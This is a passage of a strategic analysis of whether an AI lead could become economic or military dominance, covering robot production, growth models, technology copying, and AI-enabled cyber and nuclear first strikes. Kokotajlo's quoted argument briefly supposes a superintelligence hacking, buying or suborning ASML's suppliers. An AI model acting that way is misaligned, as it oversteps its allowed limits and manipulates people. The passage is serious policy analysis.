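| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |

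In the most comparable cases, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If today's trends sped up by the same factor, the output of established types of robot would double every 10 to 16 months.

Physical limits could slow the production of humanoid robots. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six months. Most parts are plentiful, except for precision reducers, the gear sets that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any.

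If the surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. Binder's round-the-clock model passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year, near the top of what their range would allow. But if each robot matches the output of four workers, 20 million robots would do the work of 80 million people, so the number of robots could fall well short of his figure without being the main limit on growth.

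### America in 1940–44 and the Soviet Union in 1928–37

American war production is the best-known example of a rich industrial country expanding as fast as it could. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling production each year on average. Total industrial output grew much less, nearly doubling by 1943 and then levelling off. Electricity generation rose by little more than half in four years. Binder's model has the same pattern, with machinery growing fastest and electricity slowest.

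The US wartime expansion started with many car factories and about eight million unemployed people. American firms also made the machine tools for the new plants, and increased machine-tool output more than sixfold between 1939 and 1942. Even so, Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run took about a year and a half from the start of construction in spring 1941 to deliver its first complete aircraft, and about three years to reach the planned rate of one an hour. By late 1943 the main constraint was a shortage of workers, a shortage that robots would remove.

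In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied about 90 percent of America's natural rubber, which nearly spoiled the war effort. The government paid for a synthetic rubber industry, which was making more than 700,000 tons a year by 1944. American chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and the country could use stockpiles and old tyres in the meantime.

The Soviet Union had a much weaker base in 1928 and bought what it lacked. Albert Kahn's Detroit firm, which had designed Ford's factories, designed more than 500 Soviet plants. An American company planned the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, Ford helped set up a car factory, and Western firms supplied much of the machinery. By official figures, steel output rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 17.7 million in 1937, doubling about every four and a half years, and electricity output rose from 5 to 36 terawatt-hours, doubling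 about every three. The government paid for imports partly by exporting grain, even during the famine of 1932–33, which killed more than five million people.

The Stalingrad tractor factory opened in June 1930 with a steel frame from the United States and modern foreign equipment. But most of its workers had never used such machines, and it needed nearly two years to reach its planned output of 144 tractors a day. An AI that watched and corrected each worker, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, might have saved much of that time. It could also have done the work of Kahn's engineers, but it could not have replaced the imported machines. The Soviet Union could buy those because Western firms badly needed orders during the Depression.

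An AI leader that already makes most of its own machinery would be in roughly the position of the United States in 1940. One that has to import the machines that make its chips, magnets and motors would be closer to the Soviet Union's position, and would need willing sellers for several years. The United States today is partly in each position.

### The pace of organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, for instance by finding out whether computer simulations could replace part of a trial. They also see a growing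 gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and those on long, open-ended tasks. Most of the work of running a new factory is open-ended.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that changed a great deal without acting as independent agents. The disagreement with Binder is partly about assumptions. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* says the framework applies unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. Binder assumes from the start that AI can replace workers entirely.

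Binder answers that slow adoption would at worst delay the industrial explosion. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer to whether the explosion will ever happen, but a poor one to whether a leader can use its lead. The measured lead in AI models is less than a year, so a three-year delay would give rivals time to reach the same starting point.

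Wartime production shows that organisations can change quickly under pressure. American car makers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 and were soon producing tanks and aircraft engines. But they kept their managers, suppliers and most of their skilled workers, and they had government orders for everything they made. An automated economy would have to replace those workers and many of the suppliers.

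The two views could be tested once robots can run an ordinary factory for months, including repairs, at a lower cost than people. If Binder is right, orders for machine tools and metals should then double within a year or so, and electricity output within about five years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most factories should still work in much the same way several years later, because permits, liability, retraining and unreliable suppliers will have held up their owners. No robots can run an ordinary factory on their own yet, so the test cannot begin. Rising sales of humanoid robots would not show which view is right, because production can double many times from a small base without much effect on the rest of industry.

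## Two economic models of whether a lead grows or fades

In Binder's model, technology stays fixed, so every automated economy ends up growing at about the same steady rate. A country that automates first pulls ahead, but once its rival has automated too, the ratio between their outputs stops changing. To become dominant through growth alone, the leader would have to keep growing faster than its rivals even after they had automated. Tom Davidson describes one way this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models several others.

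### Growth that keeps accelerating

Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. He calls the argument speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Recent economic growth has been roughly exponential, which means that countries double their output in about the same time whatever their size. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both keep growing at the same rate, it will stay eight times as large. AGI could change this because an economy could turn its output into more AI and robot labour while its technology also improved, so the growth rate itself could keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

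Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two economies that start with outputs of 1 and 2.

| kY₀t for the smaller economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 2.7 to 1 |
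| 0.4 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 20 | 11 to 1 |

At time 0.4, the smaller economy has reached 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 and the larger one 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. At time 0.5, the larger economy's output would be infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before some physical limit slows growth.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, a fixed number of years behind. In Davidson's example, a leader whose output is 50 percent larger is 14 years ahead when both economies grow at 3 percent a year. If output later doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the smaller economy.

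In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when growth would accelerate in this way. Growth keeps speeding up if advances in one field help research in others, higher output pays for more research, and these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. The assumption behind Davidson's equation is therefore coherent, but whether it holds depends on how quickly AI researchers would run out of easy discoveries.

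The gap may also close if the acceleration is temporary. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about poor countries, assuming that they automate ten years after the leading economies. In its central scenario, a fully automated economy grows 18 percent a year. After 25 years, average income in the poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. If growth then stays high everywhere, the gap stays about the same. But if the boost fades, the poor countries still benefit from it after the leaders have slowed down, and they catch up.

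### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it made everything for itself. Countries that trade also benefit from one another's output, so he argues that large trading blocs would grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading and all the other countries traded together, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc that stopped trading with the rest would outgrow them only if it already produced more than half of world output.

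Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the ratio between them from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce 73 percent of the total. The comparison is weak, because Britain took four centuries, acquired a large empire and still never came close to half of world output.

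A bloc has a better chance. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 percent of world output. But they would have to stay united, and a majority within the bloc could use the same strategy against the rest. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and those who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

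No country makes everything it needs. Davidson's example is ASML's lithography machines. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two thirds. If America had more than half of world output before the cut, it would still have more than half afterwards and be on course to outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a two-thirds loss in about 19 months.

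This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two thirds of its own output, while the others lose only one third of theirs because they own more of the chokepoints. The leader's share then falls to 43 percent, and the others are on course to outgrow it. The 19-month figure also assumes that the leader can keep doubling every year while it rebuilds the industries it has lost.

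### Copying and the effort to stop it

Davidson finds the diffusion objection the most convincing. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that its performance improved with more computing. Buyers can also take apart a robot or a chip, or distil an AI system they pay to use.

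Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much copying might help a follower catch up. In the model, a follower six months behind closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month by copying, which at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. Gan fitted these numbers to an assumed scenario, so they do not measure how fast anyone actually copies.

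Trade would spread the technology further. If American companies had the best AI, they could earn the most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the business, the factory owners might keep most of the profit.

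To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks this would take unusually strong coordination. A small group that had seized power with the help of AI might manage it, or the United States and its allies might extend their chip controls to keep AGI from authoritarian countries. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it made this effort, but he is unsure whether it would try or succeed.

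A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than any economy on Earth. But if countries divided space in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the new energy, which would preserve its lead without increasing it. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

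### Whether a company or a small state could do it

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals, but it would start with much less capital. Davidson supposes that one company gains a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company had nine months before a rival matched its AI, it would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

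Davidson considers this outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible". He later raised his estimate because he thought the nine months should start after a burst of automated software research, when the AI would be far better at designing robots. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening throughout, and its growing industrial strength would give the government a strong reason to do so.

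Kokotajlo made a stronger claim in the comments on Davidson's argument. He thinks even a small state could easily outgrow the rest of the world if it entered the intelligence explosion years ahead, or perhaps only months. A company might do the same by selling software and entertainment and spending the income on raw materials and labour for its own factories. He argues that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader advances 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product is obsolete by the time a rival has copied it.

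Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, whether slightly worse systems of their own or good ones they paid to use, so they could also copy faster. He said existing companies might also demand a large share of the gains. ASML, for instance, could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months for a better one from the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could hack ASML, buy it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson pointed out that chip companies keep their most valuable data on machines with no internet connection and in their engineers' heads. He added that ASML's factories contain many years of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient leader would need months to replace them.

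Most of this disagreement is about whether robots could build an industrial base before the lead ran out. Kokotajlo's claim about small states also holds only if nobody attacks the leader or imposes a strong embargo or blockade. Israel, his example, imports most of its raw materials and all of its most advanced lithography machines. For a state like that, assuming there is no strong embargo or blockade leaves out much of the problem of depending on others. He also conceded that the United States, with more than ten times Israel's compute, would probably catch up quickly.

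### Sytsma's three gaps

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead in income, and says such a lead does not imply that the leader could coerce anyone.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap (Δx) compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap (Δz) how widely they use it, and the hardware gap (Δh) how many chips, data centres and power plants they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means two to one and 4.6 means a hundred to one.

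| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Yearly rate at which the technology gap changes by itself: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI widens it by speeding up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Yearly rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Yearly rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
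| β | How much a lead in using AI adds to the technology lead each year, through experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology adds to the deployment lead each year | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to the hardware lead each year, through investment | 0.003 to 0.1 |

In the basic case there is enough hardware for all the AI that each side wants to use. Once any initial head start has ended, the gaps change according to

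dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

Wider use improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If copying and adoption would otherwise close both gaps, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, or "binds", the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run, so Δh replaces Δz in the first equation. If capital also adjusts fast, meaning that investors quickly supply the other machines and buildings a more productive economy can use, the income gap is Δx + Δh. The hardware gap then follows

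dΔh/dt = λhΔh + μ(Δx + Δh)

and, as long as the two gaps would close without this loop, the lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

An intelligence explosion is a separate condition, λx > 0, under which the technology gap widens without any help from deployment or income. Sytsma's mathematics also has a stricter test, λx + λz > 0, under which the technology gap grows on its own faster than the deployment gap closes. But any positive λx is enough to make a lead grow, and the simulations count every run with a positive λx as an explosion.

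### How scarce hardware can protect a leader

Suppose λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.2, so that without feedback the technology gap would halve in about five years and the deployment gap in three and a half. Let β and ρ both be 0.5. With ample hardware, the lead grows because βρ, at 0.25, exceeds λxλz, at 0.03. A deployment gap of 1 adds enough experience to sustain a technology gap of 3.3, which can sustain a deployment gap of 8.3. If the leader starts with 10 percent more income than its rival, half of that advantage from better technology and half from wider use, its income is about 100 times its rival's after 12 years.

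Now suppose hardware is the binding constraint, with λh = −0.25 and μ = 0.05. The left side of the second condition is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The right side is slightly larger, at −0.15 × (−0.25 + 0.05) = 0.03, so the lead fades. It takes about 46 years to shrink from 2:1 to 1.4:1.

If the leader invests more of its extra income in hardware, so that μ is 0.1, the left side rises to 0.05 and the right side falls to 0.0225. The lead then grows from 2:1 to 4:1 in about nine years. The shortage still limits how much AI both sides can run, but the richer side can afford to expand faster, and each expansion makes it richer. In the extreme case of a hundredfold income gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

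The lead in this example starts to grow when μ passes about 0.058. Under Sytsma's rough conversion, that means spending nearly 6 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. Worldwide spending on cloud computing was about 0.4 percent of GDP in 2025. The top of Sytsma's range, 10 percent, is comparable to a wartime mobilisation.

The example with ample hardware also could not last long. With μ at 0.05, the leader's hardware lead would grow much more slowly than its deployment lead, so hardware would become scarce and the second condition would apply.

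### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either fast or slowly, with 500 runs for each combination. Each run covered 20 years.

In about a fifth of the runs, the lead was the kind that fades. In the rest, the lead grew, though often too slowly to matter much. Sytsma therefore separately counts the runs in which the leader reached 100 times the follower's income, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years.

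| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the diverging runs that fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader had on average only about 30 percent more income than the follower after 20 years. With a longer head start, runs diverged about as often, but more of them reached a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

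Altogether, 2,024 runs, or 51 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of these, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two depended on the development flywheel alone. In the shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took three years.

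The 51 percent depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight, or 2,500, assumed an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. If only one run in ten had assumed an explosion, the overall share would have been about 13 percent. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what follows from an intelligence explosion than about how likely dominance is.

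### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma then tested two ways for a follower to respond once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and limits how fast it can turn income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

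| Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, no explosion | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, no explosion | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| Denial, with explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment, with explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an explosion and 1.3 years with one. Acting earlier helped most in the runs with an explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began while the gap was still small. Without an explosion, strong denial worked nearly as well when it began somewhat later. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so the decimals overstate their precision.

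The model also assumes that the follower can carry out these policies. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips only if it or its allies controlled a chokepoint. The Dutch government might manage this through ASML, and China could do something similar with magnets, but most countries would have nothing to withhold.

### What the models leave out

Both models treat output as a single good, so a rich leader in Sytsma's model can always turn income into hardware at the rate μ. But a real leader cannot buy lithography machines from a company that refuses to sell. An embargo would push μ towards zero. In Sytsma's equations, a lead that depends on reinvestment would then fade, while an intelligence explosion would continue as before, because the model has no direct link from hardware to technological progress. Real AI research runs on chips, so the model probably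 understates how much suppliers could slow an explosion.

The two economies in Sytsma's model also don't trade goods. Davidson discusses trade at length, but his equation leaves it out. So neither model can represent a leader whose suppliers grow rich alongside it, or a third country that sells to both sides.

Copying may also be faster than Sytsma allows. Sytsma's lower limit for λx, −0.30, comes from estimates of how quickly older research loses its value. The follower in Gan's model closes the gap about four times as fast, equivalent to a λx of about −1.28. With that value, λxλz in the worked example with ample hardware would be 0.256, just above βρ, and the lead would slowly fade instead of growing a hundredfold in 12 years. This comparison is rough because the two models measure technology differently. Still, a lag of four to eight months between American and Chinese AI models fits fast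 copying better than slow copying.

The upper limit for λx, 0.50, has even less support. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. The last two figures are guesses. The model also keeps λx constant for 20 years, so an explosion never runs out of discoveries. Sytsma notes that if copying sped up as the gap widened, even a diverging lead would level off at a large but finite size.

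Both models also assume that AI can replace people in every kind of work. Sytsma's appendix relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that extra AI adds less while human work remains important. It doesn't repeat the simulations, so it gives no new estimate of how often a lead would become decisive.

The models also leave out war and sabotage. Winter-Levy argued to Davidson that nuclear deterrence limits what a larger economy can achieve, since the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. A follower could also attack while the gap was still small. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as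 a game in which both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Data centres and power lines would be obvious targets, and a leader that spent its first years building them would have to defend them from the start.

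## Whether one strike could settle the contest before production counts

Factories matter only if a contest lasts long enough for their output to arrive. A leader in AI might end the contest before then by using better software to disable a rival's defences, weapons or AI projects within hours. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, calls such a capability a "wonder weapon" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, which he drew from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. His example is software so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that its owner could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to retaliate with its own cyberattack.

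Mitre treats wonder weapons as a possibility to plan for, without estimating how likely they are. He also describes a slower change, in which AGI alters how armies hide, find targets and command their troops. In that case, he thinks adopting a technology widely matters more than having it first.

The phrase "splendid first strike" comes from nuclear strategy, where it means destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use any. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. An attacker could destroy the weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

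### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs the least new equipment. A leader in AI already has the data centres, and copying an attack program costs almost nothing. But the leader may lack a way into the target. The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to rely on several networks with different software, and some of their equipment may not be digital.

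Testing is also difficult. If an attacker tried its program on the real network, the rival might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear war. The attacker could practise on a replica, but its accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a very secret system. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010, shows that secret rehearsal can work. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. But they had one plant to attack and many months to do it, and Iran soon replaced the roughly 1,000 centrifuges it lost.

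Even a successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy still considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, because even a delay could give the attacker time to find more of the weapons.

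British and American government tests in 2026 showed that AI had become very good at attacking ordinary networks. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model that April, it first gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. At the time, Anthropic reported that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found.

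AI can also speed up repairs. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems took an average of 45 minutes to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted. But the owners of the software still have to test and install each patch. In 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to locate the flaw.

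Offence therefore seems to be ahead of defence on ordinary civilian networks, mainly because people install fixes more slowly than AI finds flaws. The public tests did not cover isolated military networks, so we can conclude little about those. A rival whose models trail by four to eight months would also be late to find the flaws in its own systems. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, describes AI progress as "spiky", fast in some skills and slow in others. If he is right, a leader could have a dangerous cyber weapon well before it had AGI.

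In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon points out that when cyberattacks are common, commanders cannot be sure their own systems will work. If both sides have this worry, both may hesitate to start a complicated operation. A leader that could clear intruders from its own networks while disabling its rival's would not have this reason to hesitate.

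### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To destroy a nuclear arsenal, an attacker has to find submarines that can stay underwater for months and trucks that move missiles between hiding places. It then needs weapons close enough to hit all of them at nearly the same time.

The number of sensors an attacker needs depends on how far away each can detect a submarine. Suppose the submarines could be anywhere in 20 million square miles of ocean and a sensor can detect one 3 miles away. Each sensor covers about 28 square miles, so the attacker needs about 700,000. If better technology increased the range to 30 miles, about 7,000 would be enough. Scientific progress can therefore replace a great deal of manufacturing.

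*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, producing a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired.

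Pruet and colleagues do not present this as a forecast. Their evidence is that researchers have long used AI to detect the faint magnetic traces of submarines, and that AI is starting to help search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. But they report no confirmed breakthrough and say nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science.

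Physics also limits what better magnetic sensors could do. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect it only about 2.2 times as far away. Even with sensors that sensitive, the attacker in the example would still need about 150,000 of them. To increase the range tenfold, the attacker would need sensors 1,000 times as sensitive that could also filter out the magnetic noise of the sea and the Earth.

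Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. If research moved ten times faster than usual, 20 years of it would take two. But some obstacles to finding submarines do not depend on the pace of research. Seawater blocks radar, ships fill the ocean with noise, and a defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or sabotage the sensors. Russia and China can also keep their submarines in guarded waters near home. A colleague of Fearon's suggested moving them to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal.

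AI could help more quickly against mobile launchers than against submarines, because satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine. Better software would shrink the area the attacker had to bombard, and a rival might not know that the software existed, whereas a network of hundreds of thousands of ocean sensors would be visible for years before it was ready. Defenders have cheap ways to confuse the software, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks and driving the real launchers faster. In a crisis they could also attack the satellites.

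### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

A small chance of failure against each weapon adds up across an arsenal. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher. The last column adds a missile defence that stops nine out of ten surviving missiles.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that no missile gets through | The same, with missile defence |
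|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

Missile defence thus makes an imperfect first strike much more dangerous. It helps the attacker less if a submarine survives, because if that submarine fired 16 missiles, the same defence would stop all of them less than one time in five.

In reality, the chances would not be independent. If a new type of decoy fooled the attacker's software once, it might fool it everywhere, and many launchers would survive together. The attacker also couldn't measure these percentages, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. Lalwani asks whether an American president would stake the country on an AI system that had supposedly located every Chinese weapon.

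Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon reports it, Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one, and that defenders can make the task harder by adding decoys. Neither this argument nor the similar one by Burdette and colleagues rules out finding most of the weapons. Fearon's argument about testing is more convincing because it applies even to a system that can find them all.

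### The case that cheap hardware changes the balance

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the most detailed opposing argument. He thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. The country leading in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and make the country's leaders more willing to order it.

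In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. Defence would become cheaper than attack if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

His evidence doesn't support even a tenfold reduction. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, between 31 and 51 percent of spending goes on producing goods and services, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. AI could do some of the office work in production, and larger orders would lower the price of each unit, but production also includes materials, welding and launches.

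Interceptors in orbit have the further disadvantage that only a few are close enough at any moment to hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys. If one in 50 is within reach, the leader needs 50 more interceptors for each missile the rival adds at the same base. At Pimpale's lower price, those 50 would cost $5 million, five times as much as the missile. This disadvantage matters less if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles, and Pimpale expects a leader to use interceptors after such a strike.

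Missile defence is very expensive at present. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even if a defence could stop every missile, a country facing it could deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities.

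Pimpale's plan is a serious threat to deterrence in the long run, but it still requires production. The leader would have to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals could watch it do so. Only cyberattacks and better analysis of existing data could take effect before the new hardware was built, and an attacker that struck that early would have to rely on the weapons it already had.

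### What a partial success would be worth

A leader might strike without expecting to destroy every weapon. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear strategists over whether such a strike is worthwhile. Many academics think a strike that destroys 90 percent of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining weapons could still devastate the attacker. American governments have long given more weight to limiting the damage, since losing two cities is much less terrible than losing twenty.

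Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. A state with a lead in AI could accept more risk if it expected to lose fewer cities, so AI might give it more influence over Taiwan or Ukraine without letting it dominate China or Russia.

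Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a "window of vulnerability", a period in which AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. The Cold War had a milder example. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But it never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

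### Whether the result would last

Fearon expects damage to command networks to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukrainian forces switched to other means of communication, the operator shipped about 30,000 replacement modems, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

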